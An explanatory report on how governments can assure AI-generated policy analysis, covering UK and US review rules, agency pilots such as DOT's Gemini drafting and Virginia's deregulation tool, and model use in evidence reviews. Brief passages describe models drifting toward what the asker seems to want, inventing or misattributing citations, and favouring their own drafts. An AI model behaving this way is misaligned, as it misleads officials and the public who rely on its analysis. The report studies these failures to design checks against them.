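# Standards for trusting AI-generated analysis in government policymaking

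## Policy analysis in government and the rules it already has to meet

Policy analysis is the work officials do to establish what a government action would achieve, what it would cost and who would bear that cost. Economists, statisticians, social researchers and scientists inside ministries and agencies do most of it, and consultants and universities do some under contract. The analysis is for a political principal, meaning the minister, secretary or appointee who makes the decision and answers for it. Some officials now use a language model, an AI system that produces text, and often code, in response to instructions, for parts of this work.

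Governments had rules for analysis long before AI could produce it, and those rules mostly apply to the analysis itself, whatever tool was used. Britain's *Government functional standard GovS 010* (2025), for instance, covers all analysis by anyone within or on behalf of government, regardless of technique. It therefore already applies to an official who pastes a model's answer into a briefing.

### Three products and one question

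Suppose a labour department is deciding whether to make employers give outdoor workers paid rest breaks on very hot days. Its analysts would normally produce three documents.

In an evidence review, a reviewer searches for, selects and summarizes the research on a policy question, in this case whether breaks prevent heat illness and by how much. The reviewer has to decide where to search, which studies to leave out, and whether a result from sugar-cane cutters in Central America holds for roofers in Arizona.

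A regulatory impact analysis is an agency's written estimate of what a proposed rule and its alternatives would cost and achieve. The analyst applies the effect size from the evidence review to the whole workforce, puts a monetary value on the harm avoided, and compares that value with the wages employers would pay for time not worked. The analyst does the same for other options, such as requiring only shade and water, or doing nothing.

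A forecast states what will happen by a given date, ideally with a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that at least three quarters of covered employers will comply with a rule within two years. Anyone can score that forecast once the two years are up. An impact analysis also contains predictions, but they compare the country with the rule to the country without it, and nobody observes both.

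An error in one of these documents can cause errors in the others. In an invented example, the rule covers 2 million workers and costs $600 per worker a year, or $1.2 billion, while heat at work does $7 billion of harm a year, counting medical care, lost work and deaths. If the evidence review puts the reduction in harm at 20 percent, the rule saves $1.4 billion, a net gain of $200 million. At 15 percent, it saves $1.05 billion, a net loss of $150 million. The break-even point is about 17 percent, so a reviewer who leaned slightly on the more favourable studies could turn a net loss into a net gain without writing anything false. Lower compliance would shrink the gain but not reverse it. If only three quarters of employers comply, costs and savings both fall by a quarter, and the gain falls from $200 million to $150 million.

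### Who asks, who does the work and who checks it

The Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025) is the UK government's guidance on analytical quality. Its first edition, in 2015, followed a review of government modelling that ministers ordered after errors caused the competition for the West Coast rail franchise to fail. The book defines four roles. The commissioner requests the analysis, sets out the requirements and accepts the result as fit for purpose. The analyst designs, carries out and tests the work. The assurer reviews the analyst's tests, adds others where they seem necessary, reports errors back and confirms to the approver that the work is sound. The approver, usually a senior analyst or official, scrutinises the work of both the analyst and the assurer.

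One person may hold several of these roles on a quick job, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. None of the four roles includes making the policy decision. In the heat example, the head of labour-standards policy might commission the work, an economist do it, an economist from another team assure it and the chief analyst approve it, but the minister would still decide whether workers get their breaks.

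A language model has no role of its own in this scheme. The Government Analysis Function says AI models are usually "black box" models, meaning that nobody can easily see or explain how they get from input to output, and tells departments to assess their risks by the same structured method as for anything else. An analyst who uses a model to draft and then to check the draft has therefore done some testing, but the work still has no assurer.

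All analysis needs some assurance, and the amount should be proportionate to the risk. The *AQuA Book* treats risk as the effect of an error combined with its likelihood. Analysts can seldom do much about the effect, because it depends on the size of the decision, so extra checking goes into making errors less likely. Departments should not tolerate high risk. They should add checks, or consider dropping the work or transferring the risk, and if they must go ahead, the commissioner should fully understand the danger. Medium risk needs the commissioner's agreement. A two-page note on what other countries do about heat might need only a colleague's careful read, whereas an impact analysis that settles a $1.2 billion rule probably needs outside peer review as well. Untried methods need more assurance, and confidence in them grows as people test them repeatedly, so for now most uses of a language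 model need a high level of assurance.

These arrangements do not guarantee a right answer. The Department for Education made an error in the national funding formula allocations for schools for 2024-25, and its quality assurance did not catch it. It handled the mistake well afterwards, running an internal review and publishing an external one, which praised the department's openness.

Under GovS 010, the analyst and the assurer are both accountable to the commissioner, so the assurer is much less independent of the commissioner than of the analyst. This hardly matters for arithmetic slips. It matters more if the commissioner badly wants the heat rule to pass, because the analyst and the assurer are the two people best placed to object. GovS 010 also provides for audits by independent bodies, but only "where appropriate".

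### The American requirements

In the United States, the agency writes the analysis and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews it. This process is based on Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993 and which remains in force. The White House's *Regulatory Planning and Review* gives the text of the order with President Trump's amendments of February 2025. According to the Center for Effective Government, OIRA decides which rules are significant, and for each of those the agency must send it the text, a statement of need and an assessment of costs and benefits. OIRA then has 90 days to review them, with one possible extension of 30 days.

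Heavier duties apply to "economically significant" rules. Graham, writing as head of OIRA in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*, described these as generally the rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. The heat rule's effect would be twelve times that threshold. For such a rule, the agency must quantify costs and benefits as far as it can, analyse reasonable alternatives and explain its choice. According to OMB's *Circular A-4 Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer for agencies, the alternatives include not regulating at all. Unless a statute requires another approach, agencies should pick the option with the largest net benefits, while taking account of effects that are hard to measure and of who gains and loses. The legal test is looser than a calculation of net benefits. Executive Order 13563, in the Federal Register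 (2011), restates it as a "reasoned determination" that benefits justify costs, recognising that some are hard to quantify.

Circular A-4 is the manual for these calculations. OMB issued it in 2003 and replaced it in November 2023. President Trump revoked the Biden order that had led to that revision (Economic Policy Institute, *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*), then ordered OMB to reinstate the 2003 text (Federal Register, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB did so by memorandum on February 12, 2025, and its list of memoranda up to June 24, 2026 shows no later replacement, so the 2003 version is the one to use. OMB's director also restored the 1992 edition of Circular A-94, the companion circular on federal programs (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

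The two versions of the circular differ, for example, in the discount rate, the percentage by which analysts reduce benefits for each year of delay. The 2003 version calls for estimates at 3 and 7 percent, while the 2023 version used 2 percent as its default. If rest breaks prevent chronic kidney disease twenty years from now, and that benefit is valued at $1 billion, its value today is $1 billion divided by (1 + r)^20, where r is the rate. That comes to $673 million at 2 percent, $554 million at 3 percent and $258 million at 7 percent. A language model that learned from documents of several periods could easily apply the wrong version, and the resulting table would still look professional.

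Other recent orders also affect these estimates. *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten for repeal, and it required the total incremental cost of the rules that agencies finalised in fiscal 2025 to be "significantly less than zero". Because that budget counts only costs, an agency has a reason to want a low cost estimate for a rule it favours and a high one for a rule it means to scrap. Review of deregulatory actions has also become faster. Epstein Becker Green's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation*, a law firm's summary of OMB guidance from October 2025, gives a presumptive maximum of 28 days for deregulatory actions that rest on a factual record, and 14 for repeals of rules that are unlawful on their face. Such actions are also presumptively exempt from certain consultation and analysis duties in other orders,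 according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*. Stawasz, in *OIRA's Bad Benefit-Cost Analysis*, calls the difference in speed "patently lopsided". In the heat example, OIRA would have 90 days to review the rule and 28 to review its repeal, though the evidence would be the same for both.

The system is in daily use. OMB's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* lists a proposal, labeled "economically significant", on fees for Optional Practical Training, a work permission for foreign students. OIRA received it on August 20, 2026. The February 2025 amendments extended the system to independent agencies. *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, by Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for deregulation, counts 23 deregulatory actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission and 10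 by the Federal Communications Commission in fiscal 2025. However, Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, relays an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center that OIRA's form of cost-benefit analysis gives no useful guidance for a large class of tax and transfer rules.

A separate order, Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, covers scientific evidence. President Trump signed it in May 2025, and it lists nine properties that federal science should have, including reproducibility, transparency, candour about error and uncertainty, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. The order applies to the scientific information that agencies use in decisions as well as the research they produce. Its definition includes models and analyses from the social sciences, so the heat rule's evidence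 review would fall under it. Where such information has a clear and substantial effect on important policies, agencies must, within legal limits, publish the data and models behind it, including any source code, which helps outsiders check claims. A senior appointee chosen by the agency head oversees complaints and corrections. Thousands of researchers signed an open letter objecting that this gives political appointees power over scientific findings. The worry is reasonable, since the appointee may have to rule on evidence that is awkward for the agency head.

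Courts can also strike down a rule whose reasoning fails, and the Information Quality Act lets affected people ask an agency to correct what it has published.

### How a language model produces text

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) explains to policymakers in plain terms how these models generate text. The model splits the input into tokens, which are word fragments or symbols, and converts them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning in context. It processes all the tokens together and computes a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one token based on these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the pick involves chance, the same question can produce different answers.

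The probabilities come from training on very large amounts of text, with later adjustment towards what people prefer. True statements often get high probabilities because people write them often, but no step in the process checks the sentence against the facts. The problem is worst where text has a rigid form and the training data are thin, as with references. After a sentence on heat illness among farmworkers, a model can produce a fabricated citation, which combines a common surname, a real journal, a recent year and a page range, each likely enough, into a reference to an article that does not exist. A confident tone doesn't show that the citation is real, because the model learned that tone from the same text. Fourie and colleagues compare the model to a calculator that returns a plausible continuation instead of an exact number.

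The comparison suits a model working alone. Many products now connect the model to other software, which changes the errors to expect. With a search tool, the model writes a query, a separate program runs it, and the retrieved text is added to the model's input, so what the model writes next depends on a published document. This makes fabricated citations less likely, though the model can still write a reference without searching. Search does less to prevent unsupported citations, which cite a real work for something it does not say. The model still has to condense the page, and the search engine's ranking has already influenced which pages it sees.

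With code execution, the model writes a program, a computer runs it and the result comes back as text. The sums for the heat rule would then be right for whatever formula ran, but the formula and the data might still not fit the question. A model can also run forty versions of an analysis in an afternoon, which makes it easy to find one that gives the result someone wants. However, tools leave a record, so an assurer can open the retrieved pages and rerun the code, which is impossible with a paragraph that came straight from the model's training.

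Random variation in AI output does not necessarily break the existing rules. The Government Analysis Function wants analysis to be repeatable, but accepts that some methods include random processes and that repeat results will not always match exactly, as long as they are "as expected". A department could run the same heat review ten times and see whether the estimated effect stays near 20 percent. If it varies between 10 and 30 percent, the single figure in the briefing means little. Even a stable estimate could be wrong, because all ten runs can share the same mistake.

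### Serving goals and reporting facts

Officials must serve the goals of the politicians they work for and also give them accurate analysis, and these duties can conflict. GovS 010 calls for analysis "aligned to government policy and organisational objectives", but it also holds analysts to public service codes of conduct and allows them to offer constructive challenge. A labour secretary who won office promising lighter burdens on farms may ask for the cheapest workable version of the heat rule, an exemption for small farms, or the best case against having a rule. Analysts serve the secretary's goal by working out these options properly. The share of heat illness that breaks prevent does not depend on who won the election, so analysts should report the same 20 percent figure to a secretary who dislikes the rule as to one who campaigned for it.

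Critics of cost-benefit analysis are right that it can't be cleanly separated from political choices. The money value of a death avoided and the discount rate are both partly moral judgments, which is why administrations keep changing Circular A-4. But OMB publishes the discount rate in advance and applies it across agencies, so a reader who prefers 2 percent can redo the calculation. This makes the political choice legitimate. It would not be legitimate for an analyst to choose a rate for one rule, without saying so, after seeing which rate gives the answer they want, because that presents a preference as a finding.

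Analysts can check each number by asking whether it would change if the political principal's wishes changed. If it would, it should be listed among the stated goals or assumptions, along with the name of the person responsible for it. The *AQuA Book* already recommends an assumptions log that records who made each assumption, why, and who signed it off. This check is harder to enforce when a language model is used, because its answer may shift towards what the person asking seems to believe or want, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. This can happen without any official choosing the shift or noticing it.

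From here on, trusting an analysis means having reasons to rely on it that a sceptical outsider could check. For the heat rule, such outsiders might be an economist at a growers' association and another at a farmworkers' union. They would need the assumptions, the code or spreadsheet, the studies (including those the reviewer rejected), and a record of what the analyst asked the model and what it returned. Neither the agency's reputation nor a vendor's test scores could replace these. This standard is stricter than much existing practice, because a good deal of assurance happens inside departments and leaves outsiders little to inspect. Some material, such as medical records and company accounts, has to stay confidential. In those cases, the nearest substitute for open checking is an independent reviewer who has full access and publishes what they checked and what they found.

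## Deciding which parts of the work to give a model

American agencies already use language models in work that leads to rules. Examples range from a plan to have a model write most of a draft rule to software that ranks scientific papers for people to read. Some examples are on the public record, but others rest on leaked notes or a single employee's account.

### What agencies do now

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation (DOT) showed more than 100 employees how its version of Google's Gemini could draft regulations. ProPublica revealed the plan to use Gemini this way the next month, drawing on department records and interviews with six employees. The presenter took a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced something like a notice of proposed rulemaking, which sets out a proposed rule and the agency's reasons for it so the public can comment. One employee recalled that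 the document lacked the text of the rule itself. Another remembered the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. According to notes of a January meeting, DOT's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days. He thought this was possible because Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write a draft, and he told colleagues, "We want good enough."

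Employees objected that rule-writing takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes in transport rules can kill people. DOT also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff in about a year, including more than 100 lawyers, so it has fewer people to catch those mistakes.

The records show what DOT's leaders wanted, but the evidence that they have acted on it is weaker. One employee who had attended a briefing told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. DOT did not comment. In May, Skerry (2026) wrote in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, that nobody yet knew whether such a rule would survive a court challenge.

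In the summer of 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, pitched SweetREX, its tool for repealing rules, to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of documents released under freedom of information law, includes the instructions for reviewers. The tool puts each section of a regulation on a separate spreadsheet row and marks whether a statute requires it. Policy staff agree or disagree, lawyers upload the result, and the tool drafts the repeal. The instructions make elimination "the default case". A reviewer who wants to keep a section against the tool's advice should write three or four sentences of reasons, but one sentence is enough to delete a section that the tool would keep. One ground for deletion is that a rule's costs "appear to outweigh public benefits", so the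 model would make a cost-benefit judgment without an estimate to support it.

DOGE's slides promised that SweetREX would cut the time needed by more than 90 percent. They estimated that a legal team would take 10 hours to analyse and answer 100,000 comments without the tool, and 12 minutes with it. The 10-hour estimate assumes almost three comments a second, which is too fast for any legal team. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department employee said the work often took weeks, even on rules the department was hurrying. The result of the pitch is uncertain. When FedScoop wrote in May 2026, HUD's public inventory of AI uses did not list SweetREX, its press office had not said whether staff used it, and a person familiar with the documents could not tell whether any rule had changed because of it.

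Virginia did run its tool. *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025) announced a statewide review by "agentic" AI, meaning models that carry out a chain of steps by themselves. The state hired a start-up, Vulcan Technologies, on a three-month, $150,000 contract, according to VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm in quest to cut 35% of state regulations* (2025). Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, told VPM News that AI could "supplant the unelected administrative state" and carry out the will of elected officials. A vendor with that aim may well build a tool that is biased toward cutting regulations, so agencies have good reason to test the tool themselves and to secure the right to do so in the contract.

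The *End of Administration Report* (2026) from Virginia's Office of Regulatory Management puts the final cut in regulatory requirements at 35.7 percent, from 335,511 to 215,727. Most of that reduction was made without AI. The office's director, Reeve Bull, told a conference in July 2025 that it had reached 26.8 percent without the technology, according to the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulatory Functions Most Amenable to AI-Driven Process Improvement* (2025). The other nine points came after the pilot began, but the office does not say how many of those cuts the tool found. Virginia's regulations often fail to cite every statute behind them, so the tool had to search all of state and federal law, which the office says was slow and tended to produce false positives. The office also says many agencies wanted to act on more of the tool's suggestions for shortening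 guidance documents but did not have time.

Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, rescinded Executive Order 51 and all guidance on the pilot, effective July 1, 2026, in *Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (Governor of Virginia, 2026). Her order gives no reason. It still requires agencies to review each regulation every four years, though no longer with AI.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes a list of its AI uses, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig examined in National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). The list has 82 items, and many of the current ones are routine, such as scheduling and help-desk chat. Only a few relate to rulemaking, and the firm called adoption "much more aspirational than real". EPA already uses machine learning to rank scientific papers for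 its reviews of air quality standards, and one regional office is piloting a model that summarises public comments and drafts replies. As of April 2026, EPA was not yet using two other tools, one that pulls data from pesticide applications and one that picks out substantive comments.

### The case for wide use and the case against

Bull makes the fullest argument for wide use in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform*, written after he left the Virginia office. Fewer than 2 percent of federal rules count as economically significant, so almost none get a full cost-benefit analysis, and agencies have no general requirement to review old rules. Staff could never analyse them all. In Virginia's tests, a model produced a very preliminary cost-benefit analysis in about 20 seconds and a more thorough one, with studies from the web, in 15 to 20 minutes. Preliminary analyses of 1,000 old rules would therefore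 take less than six hours. Bull would use the results as a "heat map" to show officials which rules seem to cost a lot and achieve little, and they would then examine those rules closely. When the tool finds no source for a number, it guesses and labels the guess. Bull also reports that it was fairly simple to override the models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but he gives no test results.

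Skerry argues that agencies should not use AI in rulemaking at all, but because they already do, the memo also proposes ways to limit the harm. A person would have to verify every item the model relied on and then look for anything important it missed, which Skerry expects to take longer than having experts assemble the evidence themselves. Rules also involve value judgments, such as how much clean air is worth when nobody can price it, and Skerry wants people to make those judgments. For these reasons, Public Citizen considers current AI unsuitable for regulatory impact analysis.

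DOT's former acting chief AI officer, Mike Horton, who left in August 2025, compared the Gemini plan to "having a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking", ProPublica reported. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy organisation Governing for Impact, objects less to the technology than to how DOT plans to use it, and would give models "at most a supporting role". Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that a court could strike down a rule because of a model's factual errors. A court might also find that officials who merely proofread a model's output have not done the reasoning the law expects, though no court has yet ruled on that.

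Bull, Skerry and Ascher all leave the final decision to officials, so the phrase "human in the loop" applies to all three. But Bull says reviewing a model's output is far faster than producing the analysis, and Skerry says the reverse. Neither gives timings, and they are probably thinking of different work. Bull's official looks at a flagged rule and decides whether it deserves a proper study, which might take minutes. Skerry's official has to confirm that the evidence for a whole rule is accurate and complete. Checking completeness takes the most time, because omitted evidence doesn't appear in the output.

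The alternatives to using a model also differ. Without a model's rough analysis, a 1994 licensing rule that no economist has ever examined would get no analysis, whereas engineers and lawyers would do the work on a new gas pipeline rule. Bull's argument is strong for the licensing rule, but it does not apply to DOT's 20-minute drafts, which would replace work that experts now do.

What officials do with a flagged rule matters as much as the accuracy of the flag. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 old rules do more harm than good, and a model flags 80 of them along with 70 sound rules. If officials study all 150, the 70 false alarms take some time to check, but the officials find 80 bad rules that nobody was looking for. If officials instead remove flagged rules unless a reviewer objects, as in the SweetREX instructions, and reviewers miss half of the false alarms, the same flags lead to the loss of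 35 sound rules.

Bull's heat map can also only flag rules that exist, so it would never show that outdoor workers lack rest breaks. Skerry thinks agencies don't need help finding missing rules, because corporate and political opposition holds up new rules more than a shortage of ideas does.

### Where current models are strong and weak

Some of this disagreement depends on how good the models are. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, considers them good, and often excellent, at explaining and combining ideas that many people have written about, including legal and technical ones. They can do badly on specific facts unless someone gives them the relevant documents. So a model could probably explain how heat damages the kidneys, but it might be wrong about how many roofing firms in Arizona already offer breaks.

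Models also tend to follow instructions, so one asked to argue that the labour department has no power to require breaks may produce a weak case without pointing out that it is weak. Ascher reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when instructed to be candid, generally declined to make legal arguments that were plainly wrong, which suggests that instructions can help. Models tend to favour their own output too, which is a strong reason not to let one grade its own draft. AI tools sometimes struggle with formal legal language and with imprecise words such as "may", according to the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's summary of the July 2025 conference. In a regulation, that word can determine whether an inspector is required to act or only permitted to.

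Developers can automatically reward a model when its code runs or its proof holds, but they have no similar way to reward it for choosing assumptions wisely. Models may therefore improve faster at the arithmetic in an impact analysis than at deciding what to count. Ascher, a lawyer without technical training, warns that general views of what models do well can quickly become outdated, so an agency needs to test its model on the kind of work the agency does.

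### Sorting tasks by two questions

An agency can decide task by task, by asking how easily someone could find an error and what would happen if nobody did. Both questions come from Ascher's essay on first principles, which advises agencies not to use a model where checking the work takes about as much effort as doing it, and to match the amount of review to how serious a mistake would be. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule fits one court decision, but checking that it fits every relevant decision would mean repeating the research. The procedure for deciding has four steps.

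1. Describe the task narrowly, and include what happens to the output. "Handle the comments" is too broad, because it covers sorting them, finding the important ones and answering them.
2. List the errors that would matter, including omissions. Then take past work where the right answer is known, and time people finding the errors in a model's version. If that takes about as long as doing the task by hand, treat errors as expensive to find.
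3. Assume that nobody finds the error and trace what it does. It might change which option looks best, break a law or injure someone, or a later step might catch it.
4. Assign the work. Where errors are cheap to find and do little damage, let the model do the task and check a sample. Where they are cheap to find but serious, let it do the task and check every item. Where they are expensive to find but harmless, use the output only for leads that people follow up. Where they are both expensive to find and serious, a person should do the work, and the model can look for faults in it afterwards.

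The total amount of checking also has to fit the staff available, so Ascher would have the agency generate only as much as its reviewers can check. If each draft takes 8 hours to check, a team with 40 hours a week for checking should ask for no more than five drafts a week.

The table applies the procedure to eight tasks from the rest-break rule for outdoor workers.

| Task | Can someone find an error cheaply? | What follows if nobody does | Who should do it |
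|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting public comments by topic | Yes, by reading a sample from each pile | Usually little | The model, with sample checks |
| Finding every comment that needs an answer | No, because a missed comment leaves no trace in the summary | A court may strike down the rule | People, with the model as a second reader |
| Ranking studies for reviewers to read | Partly, by seeing where studies they already know end up | A missing study may shift the estimated effect | The model sets the reading order and people decide what to exclude |
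| Copying results out of studies | Yes, by comparing each number with the page | A net loss may look like a net gain | A person and the model separately, with a comparison afterwards |
| Matching a regulation to its legal authority | Yes for one statute, no for all of them | The agency repeals something the law requires | The model flags and a lawyer checks each flag |
| Writing code for the cost calculation | Mostly, by running cases that someone has worked out by hand | The totals are wrong | The model, with full testing by the assurer |
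| Supplying a missing number, such as the compliance rate | No, because there is no page to compare it with | A guess passes for a finding | An analyst who signs for the assumption |
| Choosing the preferred option | No, because the answer depends partly on values | Workers go without protection, or employers pay for too little benefit | The political principal, on advice from officials |

Comments appear twice because sorting them and finding the important ones fail in different ways. Skerry mentions a Southern California air authority that received more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against a single rule. Suppose a model marks 20,000 comments as needing no answer, and officials read a random 300 of them and find no mistakes. That is good evidence that the sorting mostly works, but at the usual 95 percent confidence, the pile could still contain about 200 important comments. To bring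 that number down to 10, officials would have to read about 5,200 comments, a quarter of the pile. Removing identical letters first would help. Ascher suggests running the model on the comments from past rules and comparing its summary with the agency's own, or checking that it picks up comments that staff have independently judged significant. These tests are worth doing, but if they can't show that the model finds nearly all the important comments, people should read the comments themselves.

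National Law Review reports that EPA told the public its pilot for summarising comments and drafting replies is not high-impact, because the output is not the "principal basis" for a decision. The second question leads to a different answer, because a court can strike down the whole rule if the agency misses a significant comment, whether or not the agency based its decision on the summary.

Saving time is a poor reason to have a model copy a number out of studies when that number decides the outcome, though it is the reason usually given. Say the heat review has 60 studies and an analyst needs 30 minutes for each, or 30 hours. With a model, the analyst spends an hour on setup and 5 minutes checking each study, or 6 hours in all. At $80 an hour, the saving is $1,920. But in the heat example, adopting the rule when breaks prevent only 15 percent of the harm loses $150 million a year. If the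 quicker method raises the chance of that mistake by even 1 in 78,000, the expected loss in the first year cancels the saving. It is better to have the analyst and the model extract the results separately and then compare the two sets. This saves no time, but it can catch slips that either would make alone.

Virginia's false positives came from matching regulations to statutes. If a rest-break regulation cites one statute but depends on two, a model that reads only the cited one will report that some of the regulation has no legal basis. A lawyer who knows the field might spot this quickly, but a policy official working through 400 spreadsheet rows might not, especially if disagreeing takes more writing than agreeing. An agency can easily fix that bias toward agreeing by asking for reasons of the same length either way and by keeping the regulation if nobody responds.

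A model's fluency is most misleading when officials are choosing an option, because it will readily recommend one and give reasons. Michael Mandel of the Progressive Policy Institute, speaking on the same panel as Bull, doubted that comparing data across states could show whether a rule should be stricter or looser, according to the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center. Bull replied that if a state with looser rules has no complaints and no evidence of harm, a stricter state has reason to look again at its own. That is a fair reason to look, but farmworkers who fear losing their jobs may not complain about heat, and a state that does not record heat illness will have no evidence of it. Officials can still ask a model for options they have overlooked, or for the strongest objections to the one they favour. But it is for the minister to decide and defend how much extra cost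 to growers is acceptable to prevent a given number of illnesses.

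## Using a model to review the research literature

A model can help with all six steps of an evidence review. Mistakes in the early steps are the hardest to notice, because a study missed in the search or wrongly screened out does not appear in the finished review. The table shows how the steps would apply to the review behind the rest-break rule.

| Step | What the model can do | What people fix beforehand | How failure shows |
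|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol (the written plan) | Point out vague terms and forgotten cases in a draft | The question, the outcomes and which studies count | Two people apply the criteria to the same abstracts and disagree |
| Search | Suggest synonyms, adapt a query to each database, look for extra papers | Databases, languages, dates, and a list of studies any good search must find | Studies on the list are missing from the results |
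| Screening | Sort abstracts into keep, discard and unclear | The criteria, and a rule that unclear abstracts stay in | Only when someone reads the discards |
| Data extraction | Copy results into a table, with the passage each came from | A form that defines every field and unit | A second extraction differs, or the passage lacks the number |
| Appraisal | Find the passages on a study's design and suggest a rating | A checklist, with rules for each rating | Ratings change between runs, or nearly every study gets the same one |
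| Synthesis | Run the agreed calculation and draft text from the finished table | Which studies to combine, and how | The conclusions leave out who was studied, or where |

### Planning the review

People should make the choices in the protocol, because each one can change the estimate. For the heat rule, they must decide whether a programme that supplied water and shade as well as breaks counts as evidence about breaks, and whether soldiers count as outdoor workers. If they decide after seeing the results, they can make the choices that produce the answer they want.

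Criteria that a colleague would understand may still be hard for a model to apply. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) rewrote the criteria of seven reviews that models had handled badly. They spelled out abbreviations, split compound rules, turned negative rules into positive ones and added definitions from the original reviews. They also removed rules that can't be checked from an abstract, such as the year of publication. The rewriting took a lot of time and improved recall only slightly, so it makes most sense to write criteria this way from the start.

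A trial run will expose some of the remaining confusion. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026), a lead reviewer and four student assistants screened the same 28 abstracts, discussed their differences and then revised the manual. Even so, the lead and the assistants later agreed on only 73 percent of the records.

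Reviewers should also decide in the protocol whether to use a model at all. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position of four bodies that publish reviews, including Cochrane, which covers health care, and the Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy. All four support the RAISE guidance (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). Reviewers may use AI if they can show that it does not compromise the rigour of the review, and they remain responsible for the result. They must declare any use that makes or suggests a judgment, such as whether a study is eligible, but generally need not declare help with spelling. The protocol should give the tool, its version, its task, the reasons for thinking it works on this kind of review, and its known limits.

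In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, a presentation to the US National Academies in April 2026, Thomas and Hair sort tools into three groups: proceed, proceed with mitigations, and do not proceed. A tool that nobody has validated for the proposed use belongs in the last group. When a model screens, extracts data from or appraises studies, they ask for it to be validated within the review by testing how well it performs on that material. For a translated search query or a draft paragraph, a person checking the output is enough. These rules don't bind a labour department, but if it adopted them, the growers' economist and the union's economist could hold it to a published standard.

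### Searching

Models have become much better at finding papers. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers Haman and Školník advised against using ChatGPT for literature reviews because most of the papers it listed did not exist. Two years later, they tested ChatGPT with its Deep Research tool, found it very effective at identifying real and influential papers, and recommended it.

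A review also needs papers that are not influential. In a pilot by Avis and colleagues in K4DD, a programme that writes rapid reviews for the UK Foreign Office, one tool favoured well-cited papers, typically by academics in the Global North. A search like that could easily miss a Nicaraguan clinic's small study of cane cutters. It is safer to use a model's search alongside an ordinary database search than in place of it. The database query is also easier for an outsider to rerun.

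### Screening

Reviewers screen studies by reading titles and abstracts, discard those that clearly do not fit, and read the rest in full. Two percentages describe how well a screener sorts the studies. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of relevant studies that the screener keeps, so low recall means the review loses evidence. Specificity is the share of irrelevant studies that the screener discards. When it is low, reviewers waste time reading studies that do not fit.

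Suppose the heat search returns 2,000 abstracts, 60 of them relevant, and the model has 95 percent recall and 90 percent specificity. It keeps 57 of the relevant abstracts and misses 3. It also wrongly keeps 194 of the 1,940 irrelevant ones, or 10 percent. The reviewers then have 251 abstracts to read instead of 2,000, and the other 1,749 are discarded.

In practice the reviewers don't know that there are 60 relevant studies. They see the 57 that the model found and 1,749 discards, so they read a random 300 of the discards and find nothing relevant. By a common rule of thumb, when a sample of n contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Here that is 1 percent, or about 17 of the discards. The model may therefore have found only 57 of 74 relevant studies, so the reviewers can show a recall of only about 77 percent. Even if the discards contain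 three relevant studies, a random sample of 300 will miss all three more than half the time.

The difference between 3 missing studies and 17 could decide whether the rule is adopted. Suppose the 57 studies found that breaks prevent 20 percent of the harm on average, and the missing ones found 5 percent. With 3 missing, the simple average of all the studies is about 19 percent, and the rule's benefits still exceed its costs. With 17 missing, the average is 16.6 percent, just below the break-even point of about 17 percent. Real reviews give larger studies more weight, but missing studies can still skew the result, and the risk is greatest if studies with weak results describe their topic in unusual words.

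To prove 95 percent recall, the reviewers would have to read about 920 of the abstracts the model discarded and find nothing relevant. The lead reviewer in the study by Figalová and colleagues took just over a minute per record. At that speed, screening all 2,000 abstracts by hand takes about 35 hours. Using the model takes between 9 and 10 hours with a check of 300 discarded abstracts, and about 20 hours with a check of 920, still about 15 hours less than screening by hand.

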